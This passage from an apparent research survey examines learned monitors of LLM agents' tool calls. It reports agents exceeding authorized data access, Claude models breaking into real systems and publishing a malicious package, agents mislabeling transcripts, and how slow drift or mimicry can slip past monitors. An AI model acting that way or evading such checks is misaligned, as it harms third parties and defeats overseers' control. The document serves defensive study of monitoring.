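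The argument that mining saves labor is weaker when a written policy already exists. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the shop's policy into rules. In a test with Qwen3-8B, these rules gave the same compliance and task completion as human-written rules. The test covered only one model in one setting, but it suggests that translating an existing policy will often take little work.

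Written rules also leave gaps. In STAC, 136 of the 483 attacks ended in an action that none of the five general rules covered, such as changing a spam filter or a calendar. The expert rules that AutoSpec started from missed most of the unsafe robot runs.

Small encoding mistakes can also disable a rule that looks sensible. Kekatos and colleagues first recognized approvals by keywords that included "ack", short for "acknowledge". Those letters also occur in "Slack", so the monitor treated inviting or removing a Slack user as an approval and suppressed later alarms in the same run. Correcting this and a similar error raised detection on the Slack tasks from 40.3% to 63.9%. Someone has to check such keywords again whenever a tool is renamed. A miner can at least list the tools and sequences that occur, so the rule author can see what the rules fail to cover.

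### Mined rules with human approval

A person can decide which of a miner's proposed rules to use. For the email assistant, a reviewer might keep "every send has an earlier read or contacts call", reject the three-call limit, and change "no send has a later delete" to allow deletions that the user requested. The reviewer could also add the known-address rule.

The evidence from ordinary software is mixed. Ammons and colleagues' miner found the X11 rule with an expert's help, but almost all the alarms from the mined Java rules that passed Legunsen and colleagues' brief inspection were still false. One likely reason for the difference is that the X11 expert saw particular traces that broke the proposed rule, which can show a reviewer that a reasonable-looking rule would stop legitimate work.

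The closest comparison for agents comes from Xiao and colleagues, who replayed AgentDojo runs from 22 models. Rules written from descriptions of the tasks and their environment reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%, with a false-positive rate of 0.8%. Rules mined from the recorded attacks reduced it to 1.7%, with a false-positive rate of 0.3%. But the mined rules included the attackers' addresses and were tested on the same attacks, so the result doesn't show how well they would work against a new attacker. The rules written from descriptions also had an advantage, because they used the benchmark's reference solutions to decide which recipients and other targets were legitimate.

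ContrAgent has a language model draft formulas, then translates each one back into ordinary language for a person to review, but Xiao and colleagues don't measure how many errors reviewers catch. The later corrections to Soteria's rules show that even a clause-by-clause review can miss errors. None of these studies mines rules from an agent's normal runs, has people approve them, and then tests the approved rules on new attacks.

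Replaying a proposed rule on recorded runs would give reviewers concrete cases like those the X11 expert had. Xiao and colleagues replayed their customer-service rules on traces from 23 models. The false-positive rate on safe traces was below 1% for 19 of the models and 4.5% at worst. An operator could do the same with a mined rule and read every run it would have stopped. The replay should use runs that were not used to mine the rule, because a mined rule will fit the runs it came from.

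## Can a model of normal behavior reveal a misaligned agent?

A monitor can compare a hijacked run with the agent's other runs, which show how the agent behaves without the attack. This comparison may not work for a misaligned agent, because every run the monitor learned from may already reflect the tendencies it is supposed to catch.

Suppose two offices use the same email assistant, which searches the manager's mailbox for background before it drafts a reply, but only one office allows this search. Both record the same traces, so a program that learns only from traces must produce the same monitor for both, and that monitor will be wrong in one of them. More traces or a finer abstraction won't help, because the traces don't show what each office permits. Somebody has to supply that information separately, for example as labels, a written policy or a set of checked runs.

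Unusual behavior is therefore not the same as harmful behavior. The monitor accepts the mailbox search in the office that forbids it because the search is usual there, even though it is harmful. The first time the assistant stops halfway through a task to ask whether an invoice is genuine, the monitor may flag this unusual but harmless behavior.

A monitor's chance of detecting a misaligned agent depends on how the misbehavior relates to the recorded traces. The agent may have misbehaved from the start, may misbehave only in rare conditions, or may do harm through steps that are each common.

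### Misbehavior from the start

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents exceed what a task allows when there is no attacker. In one example, a user asks for a follow-up email, and the contact record contains everything the agent needs. But the agent also queries the private customer history and searches a manager's mailbox to improve the draft.

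The benchmark has 648 tasks in seven domains, including office work, finance and security. Its designers meant each task to be possible within its limits, but details in the tool results make an unauthorized shortcut seem natural without telling the agent to take it. The limits, written B = (D, T, S, H), are the data the agent may read, the tools it may use, the scope of the task and how long the agent may continue. A run counts as drift if any call breaks a limit. A program checks each call against a list of violations for the task, and a language model judges whether the agent completed the task.

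Cao and colleagues collected 25,207 runs from 13 models. The table gives the results for six of them.

| Model | Completed the task | Drifted | Completed without drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 81.3% | 25.0% | 62.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.7% | 16.8% | 53.3% |
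| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

Collecting more data than the task allowed was the most common failure for all 13 models when counted by tasks affected. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did it on 54.2% of tasks. When counted by runs, Llama-3.3-70B is an exception, because it exceeded the scope of the task slightly more often. The agents also tended to drift repeatedly on the same tasks. On tasks where Claude Sonnet 4.6 drifted in at least one of four runs, it drifted in about 86% of runs.

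These rates don't apply to ordinary work, because Cao and colleagues kept a task only if at least two of eight trial runs drifted. Half of those trial runs used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model with the highest rate. A person who checked 20 of the tasks judged that only 70% could be completed within the limits. But on 86.18% of the tasks analyzed, at least one run by one of eight models succeeded without drift, so most tasks could be completed without overstepping.

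Discarding failed runs before mining such traces would not remove the drift. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 92.3% of its runs but only 39.9% without drift, so about 57% of its successful runs contain a violation, the same share as in all its runs. Over-collection doesn't stop an agent from finishing and may improve the result.

Dropping rare behavior doesn't help either. Suppose 86 of the operator's 100 runs of the email task include a search of the manager's mailbox before the draft. A template miner with a threshold of 0.8 would learn the rule "every draft has an earlier mailbox search". The monitor would accept the 86 runs that overstepped and raise false alarms on the other 14. TraceAegis would accept the search after a single run that included it. The frequent rule violations that Sharma and colleagues found with AgentPex would cause the same problem.

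### Misbehavior in rare conditions

If an agent misbehaves only in rare conditions, most of its recorded runs are clean, and the first bad run should look different from them. A learned monitor then has roughly the same chance of catching it as it has of catching a hijack.

In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic described four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. In each prompt, the model was told that its task was to retrieve a secret from a fictional target and that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 registered an email address and published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

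Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents, which comprised six runs, or about one run in 23,500. At that rate, an operator would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of recording at least one. But when Anthropic recreated elements of the PyPI incident, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The incidents were rare because few exercises both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within their limits, a combination Anthropic had never tested before. Recreating unusual conditions may therefore reveal more about such an agent than recording thousands more ordinary runs.

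Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) lists milder cases. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its page-fetching tool, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. The form was a homicide tip to a local police department. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, and left the name and contact fields empty.

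#### What would a learned profile have flagged?

Anthropic did not test a learned profile on these cases, so the table below is an inference from Anthropic's descriptions of them. It assumes that the profile was learned from earlier runs of the same kind in which the agent behaved as intended, and that the abstraction records the type of action and whether the destination is on the public internet.

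| Action | Flagged? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Registering an account and publishing a package on PyPI | Probably | Isolated exercises contain no public registrations or uploads |
| Entering a real company's database with leaked credentials | Only because of the destination | Using credentials that the agent has found is ordinary in a hacking exercise |
| Attacking a real company whose name resembles the fictional target's | Only because of the destination | The attack itself is what the exercise asks for |
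| Exploiting a software flaw during another kind of task | Probably | Ordinary tasks seldom involve it |
| Sending the police a false tip | Probably not | An agent that browses the web often submits forms |
| Using link shorteners | At first | The profile accepts the trick if earlier runs used it |

In the PyPI incident, the profile would probably have raised an alarm at the registration, before anyone installed the package. The break-in would have looked much more like normal work. If the abstraction had reduced every action to "run a shell command", the profile would have flagged nothing.

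The four incidents in the September assessment happened in exercises that were supposed to be isolated, so a written rule against any connection to the public internet would have covered all of them without a learned profile. In a letter to Anthropic published by Rep. Casar's office, US lawmakers asked whether anyone had noticed unexpected outbound traffic before July 23 and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing network logs. Anthropic has since added a classifier that blocks unexpected internet access in real time, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

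That rule would not have worked in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, because the institute had deliberately enabled internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. Behavior that is rare across all of an agent's work can be common in the recordings of one job. A miner that learned from all 43 runs would find that the agent stayed within the exercise in only 34 of them (79%), so with a threshold of 0.9 it would drop the rule "stay within the exercise".

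The profile might also have flagged the wrong behavior. In another of the September incidents, an internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real. It wrongly concluded that it wasn't and broke into other people's accounts, but stopped when it realized its mistake. Tests of whether the internet is real are probably rare in hacking exercises, so a profile could flag them, even though they were among the more cautious things the model did.

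A profile of tool calls has one advantage over some of the monitors that Anthropic tested on these incidents. Its new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the run would have missed the PyPI incident, because that reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. A monitor that uses only calls and destinations can't be misled by the model's reasoning. But Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught the behavior in the incidents without a learned profile, so it is unclear how much a profile would add.

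### Harm through common steps

In Anthropic's case studies, misaligned agents altered records, made a hidden code change and mislabeled transcripts. Editing a record, changing code and attaching a label are everyday tool calls. An outsider who controls an agent may choose such calls to avoid notice, but a misaligned agent may use them simply because they are part of its job.

If the email assistant reads a customer's complaint about the assistant's own mistake and deletes the message, the trace is "read, delete". This is one of the assistant's five recorded traces, and an ordinary deletion produces the same one. A monitor could flag the deletion only if it had access to the message and some way to tell which messages the office needs to keep.

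Statistics over many runs can sometimes reveal what a single run can't. Suppose an agent labels transcripts as safe or unsafe, and 10% of them really are unsafe. It then begins to label one in ten of the unsafe transcripts as safe, so the share labeled unsafe falls from 10% to 9%. For an 80% chance of noticing the drop, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the number of labels needed is about

[(1.645 × √(0.10 × 0.90) + 0.842 × √(0.09 × 0.91)) / 0.01]² ≈ 5,400.

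Even then, the operator can't tell whether the agent has changed or the transcripts have become safer. Checking the agent's labels takes less effort. One in 91 of the transcripts labeled safe has a false label, so a careful reviewer who rechecks about 270 of them has a 95% chance of finding at least one false label. Rechecking works because the reviewer compares the labels with the transcripts instead of with the agent's past behavior.

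### Choosing a different reference

If the agent's own recordings are suspect, the operator can learn from something else. The evidence for each alternative is thin.

**Vetted runs.** People could check the recordings and discard the bad runs. Of 1,000 benchmark runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6, about 400 would be both successful and free of drift, which would leave some to learn from. Le Goues and Weimer's results for ordinary software also suggest that a well-chosen minority of traces can be enough. But reviewers have to know the limits of each task. The drift benchmark lists 3,911 possible violations, about six per task, and an office would have to work out its own list. Some tasks may have no clean runs, so a monitor would raise false alarms whenever those tasks came up. Cao and colleagues did not test how well vetting works by training a monitor on the clean runs and trying it on the others.

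The monitor would also need to know the request, as in Sapien's payment example, because querying the customer history is excessive for writing a short follow-up email but necessary for summarizing past orders.

Training a monitor on a second model's runs helps reveal misalignment only if that model has different faults. All 13 models in the drift study over-collected data, so a monitor learned from one would accept some of the same behavior in another. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B completed about as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and drifted less, but still drifted in 43.4% of its runs. Llama-4-Maverick hardly drifted, but it completed so few tasks that a monitor trained on its runs would reject much useful work. Changing the agent framework had a similar drawback. When Qwen3.6-35B-A3B used a framework that separates planning from execution, it drifted in 8% of runs instead of 61%, but the share of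 its drift-free runs that succeeded fell from 94% to 23%.

Process mining began with records of what people do in organizations, so tools for comparing agents' work with people's work exist. But Cao and colleagues report no human runs of their tasks, and the tests of TraceAegis, ProbGuard and Agent-Sentry had no human baseline either. People may complete a task through different steps than an agent does, which would cause false alarms. They also sometimes read files they have no reason to open, so a human baseline could include that behavior as normal.

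Comparing an agent with another version of itself can help reveal misalignment, because versions can behave very differently. In Anthropic's recreation of the PyPI scenario, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Claude Mythos 5. At these rates, 20 runs of each model would give about six harmful runs for each of the first two and 16 for Mythos 5, a difference that is easy to notice. But Anthropic already knew which situation to recreate and which actions to count. An automatic comparison of call patterns could detect that two versions behave differently, but someone would still have to decide which one behaves better. The comparison would also miss any fault that both versions share.

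A person could inspect the learned model and judge whether the behavior in it is acceptable. The best evidence comes from Fournier and colleagues, who found the manager agent's forbidden tool calls by comparing a map of its runs with its written instructions. A reader should also be able to spot over-collection, since the map would show a mailbox search before most drafts and the reader could question it. A reader would not be able to spot mislabeled transcripts, because a map of tool calls shows that the agent attached a label but not whether the label was true. The map may also leave out rare behavior if the miner discards uncommon transitions. As with AutoSpec's rules, it is unknown how often a reader would notice a fault.

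### Monitoring and claims of low risk

AI developers rely partly on monitoring when they argue that their models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes pervasive misalignment (roughly, misbehavior from the start) from context-dependent misalignment (roughly, misbehavior in rare conditions). Anthropic considers it "likely" that its safeguards would mitigate catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" for unknown pervasive misalignment. The argument also depends on evidence that the models have limited ability to act covertly and that earlier tests would have revealed pervasive misalignment.

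METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

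The review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions. If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, the case for low risk currently depends more on what the models can't do than on what monitors would catch. That case weakens as models become more capable, so monitoring would have to provide more of the evidence.

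## What happens when the agent, its tools or its tasks change?

A learned monitor describes the behavior of the agent that produced its training traces. It goes out of date when normal behavior changes over time, which is called concept drift. AWS's guide for operators, *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, uses the term more narrowly to mean a change in how inputs lead to outputs, and calls a change in the inputs data drift. Under these definitions, the email assistant has data drift if its users ask for more deletions, and concept drift if it handles the same requests differently. Either change can cause false alarms, so the broader definition, which covers both, suits monitoring better.

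What counts as acceptable can also change, but traces alone can't show this. For example, an office might forbid a mailbox search that it used to allow.

### Where does drift come from?

The most obvious source of change is a new model version. Few studies measure how tool use differs between versions of one model. The best evidence comes from *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026), which compared several versions on the same 110 coding tasks.

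| | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls per run | 47.2 | 42.8 | 33.2 | 47.6 | 24.4 | 24.2 | 12.8 |
| File reading, share of actions | 32.3% | 28.4% | 25.8% | 27.8% | 29.2% | 26.4% | 30.3% |
| Reads that use the command "sed -n" | 6.9% | 58.8% | 61.0% | 57.7% | 53.6% | 87.4% | 76.4% |
| Edits made by a Python script | 0.3% | 4.6% | 4.3% | 7.7% | 55.1% | 69.0% | 72.1% |

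From Opus 4.6 to 4.7, file reading fell only slightly as a share of all actions, but the share of reads that used "sed -n", which prints chosen lines of a file, rose from 6.9% to 58.8%. The upgrade would barely affect a monitor that records each of these actions as "read a file", but most reads would be new to a monitor that records the exact command. A coarse abstraction therefore stays usable for longer, though it also hides more attacks. Behavior also does not change steadily in one direction across versions. Opus made fewer calls with each release until Opus 5, which returned to the level of Opus 4.6.

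*Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a second comparison, using tasks such as booking cinema seats and restoring failed requests. GPT-5.4 looked up its records of earlier work 0.14 times per task and GPT-5.5 did so 6.41 times, although both made about 13 or 14 calls per task to the environment. Neither study ran a learned monitor on the new version, so we don't know how much an upgrade raises the false alarm rate in practice.

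An operator can also cause drift without changing the model. When Badertdinov and Golubev raised the reasoning effort of Opus 4.8 from low to the highest setting they tested, its calls per run rose from 31.3 to 54.4, and the share of runs in which it reviewed its changes after the last edit rose from 12.7% to 66.8%. Revised instructions also change behavior. In *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026), a study of the instruction files that coding agents load, adding a rule raised compliance with it by 36 to 54 percentage points in all 16 models tested.

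New tools are harder for a monitor because it has no data on them. Abbasi and colleagues point out that a detector based on tool counts represents a run that uses only unknown tools as a row of zeros, the same as a run with no calls. Familiar tools can also start to behave differently. Huang and colleagues changed rules and resource locations without telling the agents. The average number of tool rounds rose from 10.72 to 12.70 on the first affected task, then fell to 11.21 by the fourth. A monitor could therefore raise false alarms while an agent adapts sensibly to a change.

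New users and tasks are a third source of change. They can cause false alarms even when the agent and its tools stay the same, as unfamiliar requests did for Agent-Sentry.

Finally, an agent's behavior may change slowly within a long run. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes coding agents that gradually forget a user's constraints or repeat mistakes the user has already pointed out. Its detector reached an AUROC of 0.83 on real coding sessions, but it scores the user's prompts, not the agent's tool calls.

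#### Changes that nobody announces

Operators don't always know that something has changed. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offer versioned model names, but only five document a name that keeps an operator on one fixed version. Many operators instead use a general name, which the provider can point to a newer model. Only two companies publish a central list of which version each general name currently refers to. Providers can also change system prompts, safety classifiers or routing without changing any name.

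Outsiders can test for such changes by sending the same prompts regularly and comparing the answers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports 37 likely changes found this way, 34 of them in models with public weights, where users might expect more stability. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026), which used hourly checks, the first check after a deliberate change detected four of the five kinds tested. The fifth, a slight change in the randomness of the answers, took 18 checks to detect.

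### Three statistics for detecting drift

In *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026) proposes comparing an agent's recent tool use with an earlier baseline by how often it uses each tool, in what order, and with what arguments. *DriftGuard* (2026), a system for detecting harmful changes in an agent's memory, also examines tool choice, arguments and the structure of a run.

Suppose an upgraded email assistant always looks up contacts first. The table shows how each version handles the same 1,000 requests.

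| Old version | Upgraded version | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| read, send | contacts, read, send | 380 |
| read, read, send | contacts, read, read, send | 150 |
| contacts, read, send | contacts, read, send | 100 |
| contacts, send | contacts, send | 150 |
| read, delete | contacts, read, delete | 200 |
| read, read, delete | contacts, read, read, delete | 20 |

**Tool frequencies.** A chi-squared test compares the observed count O of each tool in each period with the count E expected if the proportions had not changed:

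χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E.

In samples of 100 runs from each version, contacts calls rise from 25 to 100, while reads stay at 102, sends at 78 and deletions at 22. If the proportions had not changed, the expected numbers of contacts calls would be 53.6 and 71.4. The eight terms sum to χ² ≈ 35, far above the 7.8 needed for significance at the 5% level. That threshold is only approximate, because it assumes independent calls and the calls in one run depend on each other. The statistic also grows with the sample size, so a busy agent will show statistically significant drift after trivial changes.

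The edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, between two call sequences is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. For example, the distance between "read, send" and "contacts, read, send" is 1. If the operator replays the same requests on both versions, the average distance here is 0.75, because three quarters of the runs gain one call.

**Argument values.** The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the new proportions p of each value with the old proportions q:

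D = Σ p ln(p / q).

If the share of emails that go to outside addresses rises from 10% to 30%, D = 0.3 ln 3 + 0.7 ln(7/9) ≈ 0.15. If the distribution doesn't change, D is 0. A value that never occurred before has q = 0, which makes D infinite, so a single email to a new customer would set off the alarm unless the operator smooths the counts or groups the addresses.

All three statistics measure how much behavior has changed. A harmless upgrade and a widespread hijacking could give the same result.

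A threshold also has to allow for chance variation between samples. In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) simulated a drift monitor with a baseline of 500 runs and a recent window of 100. When they set the threshold by comparing two halves of the baseline, the monitor flagged unchanged agents about 90% of the time instead of the intended 5%, because a sample of 100 runs varies more by chance than one of 250. Setting the threshold with samples of the correct sizes solved the problem.

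#### What did Agent Drift find?

Rath combines the three tool statistics with nine others, such as the similarity of answers and the rate of human intervention, into an "Agent Stability Index" from 0 to 1. An agent counts as drifting if the index stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions. The index first fell below 0.85, which Rath defines as the first detectable decline, after a median of 73 interactions. Agents that drifted badly completed 50.6% of their tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones, and needed about three times as many human interventions.

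All of these data come from Rath's simulation of 847 workflows, not from deployed agents, although the paper's discussion of its limitations mentions data from financial services and observation windows of up to 18 months. The results follow from the simulation's assumptions, so they are not evidence of how often or how quickly real agents drift.

The index would also be poor at detecting changes in tool use, because the three tool statistics together have a weight of only 0.25. If all three fell to zero while everything else stayed perfect, the index would be exactly 0.75, which is not below the threshold. An agent could therefore replace its entire pattern of tool use without counting as drifting. An operator who wants to monitor tool calls should look at the three statistics separately.

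### Before and after relearning

The upgrade also affects a monitor that checks single runs. Suppose the operator uses the k-tails machine with k = 1, learned from the original five traces. On the old version, it accepts every common sequence and flags only "read, read, delete", so 2% of benign runs raise an alarm.

After the upgrade, the machine still accepts every run that ends in a send. But it flags all the deletions, because the recordings it was learned from contain no deletion in a run that began with a contacts call. The false-positive rate rises from 2% to 22%. The operator then relearns the machine from recordings that contain the four common new sequences.

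| Traces used for learning | False alarms, old version | False alarms, upgraded version |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 2% | 22% |
| New | 75% | 2% |
| Old and new | 2% | 2% |

Relearning from the new traces brings the rate back to 2%. But if the operator has to return to the old version, the new machine will flag every run that begins with a read. Learning from both sets of traces avoids this, but the resulting machine accepts more traces than the other two combined. Of the possible traces of up to four calls, the old machine accepts seven and the new one four, and together they accept eight different traces. The machine learned from both sets accepts those eight and one more, "read, read, read, delete".

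### When should the operator relearn?

| Response | False alarms after an upgrade | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Relearn on a fixed schedule | Continue until the next date | The date has nothing to do with the change |
| Relearn on a sliding window of recent runs | Stop once the new behavior is in the model | Bad behavior can enter the model too |
| Add only reviewed traces | Continue until someone reviews them | Reviewing takes time |
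| Suspend the agent and rebuild | None while the agent is offline | The operator has to know about the upgrade |

With monthly relearning and 1,000 runs a week, an upgrade just after one relearning date would cause about 800 extra false alarms before the next. AWS recommends collecting two to four weeks of data for the first baseline, then updating it on a rolling basis, weekly for agents under active development and monthly or less often for stable ones. It warns that a baseline frozen at deployment "will eventually flag every day as anomalous". With a four-week window, though, a task that comes up once a quarter drops out of the baseline before it recurs.

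Reviewing every new trace is slow, but reviewing only a sample can miss a harmful run. In the email example, 200 of the 220 alarms have the same sequence, "contacts, read, delete". A reviewer might check ten of them at random and approve the pattern. If one of the 200 runs deleted evidence of an attack, the reviewer had a 95% chance of missing it.

Wang's detector adds a test after the review. Users mark its alarms as right or wrong, and a program uses these labels to adjust the model. The program accepts the new version only if its AUROC on a fixed set of examples rises by more than 0.005. This test prevents an update from making the detector worse on those examples, but it can't show whether the updated detector accepts bad behavior that the examples don't cover.

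Narayanan and Nagaraj propose the strictest procedure. Whenever the model version changes, the operator suspends the agent, discards the old baseline, and reruns the agent's validation tests to build a new one. People must review at least 10% of the runs in the new baseline. The agent may return to work only after it passes, with no exceptions for the two higher-risk classes. A change to the system prompt also requires new tests. Their monitor compares the agent's written reasoning, rather than its tool calls, with the baseline, and they tested it only on synthetic data, but the procedure would also suit a monitor that compares tool calls.

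Narayanan and Nagaraj require 500 runs for the highest-risk agents and 50 for the lowest. A legitimate pattern that occurs in 1% of runs has a 61% chance of being absent from 50 runs, but less than a 1% chance of being absent from 500. Suspension also depends on the operator learning of the change in time, which is difficult if the provider doesn't announce it. The operator could use a fixed model version where one is available and run regular fingerprint checks where one isn't.

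Rebuilding has a more serious weakness, because the new baseline will include any bad behavior of the new version as normal. It is safer to compare the two versions before relearning. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, suggest running both on a fixed set of requests and calculating the share whose type of outcome changes. For the upgraded email assistant, 75% of the sequences change but none of the outcome types do, since requests that led to a send or a deletion still do. This is reassuring, though the measure would miss a change in who receives the emails.

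### The dilemma in automatic updating

Suppose the email assistant searches the manager's mailbox in 10% of its runs. The monitor raises an alarm in any week when this share is more than five percentage points above the reference level. The table compares gradual overstepping, which raises the share by one point every week, with a legitimate upgrade, which raises it by 20 points at once. It ignores chance variation.

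| Reference level | Gradual rise | Sudden legitimate jump |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the previous 4 weeks | No alarm | Alarms for 3 weeks |
| Average of the previous 12 weeks | Alarms from week 7 | Alarms for 9 weeks |
| Fixed baseline | Alarms from week 6 | Alarms every week |

With a four-week window, the share of runs in which the assistant searches the mailbox is never more than 2.5 points above the recent average, so the monitor raises no alarm, even though the share reaches 62% after a year. The fixed baseline detects this drift early but keeps flagging the behavior that changed with the upgrade. Lengthening the window makes slow drift easier to detect but prolongs the false alarms after an upgrade, and shortening it has the opposite effects.

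*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) proves a version of this result for a simple detector that measures how far new data lie from the average of past data. The amount of misleading data needed to shift the average grows exponentially with the size of the shift if the detector keeps all past data, but only in proportion to the shift if it keeps a fixed number of data points. Keeping all past data is therefore safer, but it makes the detector adapt poorly to legitimate change.

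They also found that gradual corruption becomes much harder if the attacker supplies only a limited share of the data and the operator stops updating when false alarms increase. Neither protection carries over easily to agents. A misaligned agent may produce all the traces its monitor learns from. A legitimate upgrade also increases false alarms, so the operator would stop updating the monitor just when it needs updating.

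A monitor that chooses its own training data can still learn to treat bad behavior as normal. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) describes a monitor that uses models' internal activity and can refine its definition of normal behavior with data from agents it has already classified as normal. If it wrongly classifies a slightly bad agent as normal, data from that agent can affect how it classifies later agents.

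It is better to keep two references, a sliding window of recent runs for everyday alarms and a fixed set of reviewed runs for measuring how far behavior has moved in total. When they give different results, the operator can check whether the change coincides with an upgrade or a new tool, a comparison that AWS also recommends. If the recent runs are suspect, the operator can generate clean ones in a sandbox, which *ProvAgent* (2026) suggests for intrusion detection on ordinary computers. This would not help if the agent also misbehaves in the sandbox. The operator may also have to build storage for the references, because current agent frameworks don't maintain behavioral baselines across sessions, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026).

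### Models that only add patterns

Many operators will respond to a false alarm by adding the trace to the accepted set. If they never remove anything, each envelope contains the one before it:

E₁ ⊆ E₂ ⊆ E₃ ⊆ …

On any fixed set of benign traces, the false-positive rate can then only fall or stay the same, and so can recall on any fixed set of attacks. An operator who tracks only false alarms will see steady improvement even while the monitor catches fewer attacks.

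Mistakes also accumulate, because no later update corrects them. If each update has a 2% chance of admitting a harmful pattern, the chance that at least one of 50 updates does so is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. TraceAegis would have this problem if its operator kept adding runs, but AutoSpec can also tighten its rules because it learns from labeled unsafe runs.

To prevent this, an operator can give each accepted pattern an expiry date and require a new review if the agent hasn't used it for several months. Rare but legitimate tasks will then cause an occasional false alarm. The operator can also keep a collection of known attacks and rerun it after every update, which will at least reveal any loss of recall on those attacks.

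## Can an adversary do harm while staying inside the learned limits?

Mimicry means doing harm through actions that a learned model accepts as normal. An operator can test a monitor against known attacks to find which ones it misses, but an adversary can use anything the monitor accepts.

If a monitor blocks every trace outside its envelope E, the remaining risk comes from the harmful traces inside E. This set is E ∩ H, where H is the set of all harmful traces. Inoue and Somayaji (2006), in *What Happened to Anomaly Detection?*, define mimicry in nearly the same way for ordinary programs, as the overlap between attacks and the behavior that a monitor classifies as safe. They argue that every practical monitor has this overlap because it observes only a few features of what a program does.

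### Computing the overlap

If state machines describe both sets, a program can check whether they overlap. It runs the two machines side by side and tracks pairs of states, one from each machine.

1. Start with the pair of starting states.
2. For each symbol that both machines can follow from a pair, add the pair of states that it leads to.
3. Stop when no new pairs appear. If a trace may end in both states of some pair, the sets overlap, and the path to that pair is an example. Otherwise, no trace of any length belongs to both sets.

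The procedure always finishes, since machines with m and n states have at most m × n pairs.

For example, a machine that detects the harm "a delete after a send" needs three states: no send yet, a send with no later delete, and a delete after a send. The loosest of the email machines, learned by k-tails with k = 0, has two states, so there are six ways to pair a state from each machine. Only three pairs are reachable, because the learned machine has no transitions after a send or a delete, and none of the three includes the state for a delete after a send. The learned machine therefore rejects every trace that has a delete after a send, however long the trace is.

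The table gives the shortest harmful trace that each email machine accepts, for three kinds of harm.

| Harm | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A delete after a send | None | None | None |
| A send with no earlier read or contacts call | "send" | None | None |
| An email to an attacker after a read | "read, send" | "read, send" | "read, send" |

A stricter machine removes the second overlap but not the third. An honest reply and the theft of a security code have the same sequence of tool names, "read, send". That sequence is one of the five recorded traces, and k-tails always accepts the traces it learned from, so no value of k removes this overlap. The operator could remove "read, send" by hand, but the monitor would then block ordinary replies.

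The monitor has to observe more instead. If the symbols also record the source of the address, a state machine learned from honest replies accepts none of the traces this attack produces.

This test requires someone to describe the harm first. An operator who could describe all harmful traces would use that description as the monitor and wouldn't need a learned one. For a single kind of harm, though, the test either proves that the learned limits exclude it or produces an example of a harmful trace they allow, before any attack happens. Tiffany and colleagues similarly checked whether any sequence permitted by Sapien's policies could achieve an attacker's goal.

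### From system calls to provenance graphs

According to Inoue and Somayaji, David Wagner and Drew Dean suggested in 2001 that monitors that check system calls, such as the one by Forrest and colleagues, were vulnerable to mimicry. Two groups demonstrated it in 2002.

Defenders responded by recording more. Some added the arguments of each call or the part of the program that made it. Others moved to provenance graphs, which record how all the processes, files and network connections on a computer affect each other. *UNICORN* (2020), a detector that uses these graphs, cites mimicry as one reason for the move, because a short sequence of system calls leaves out the history behind each call.

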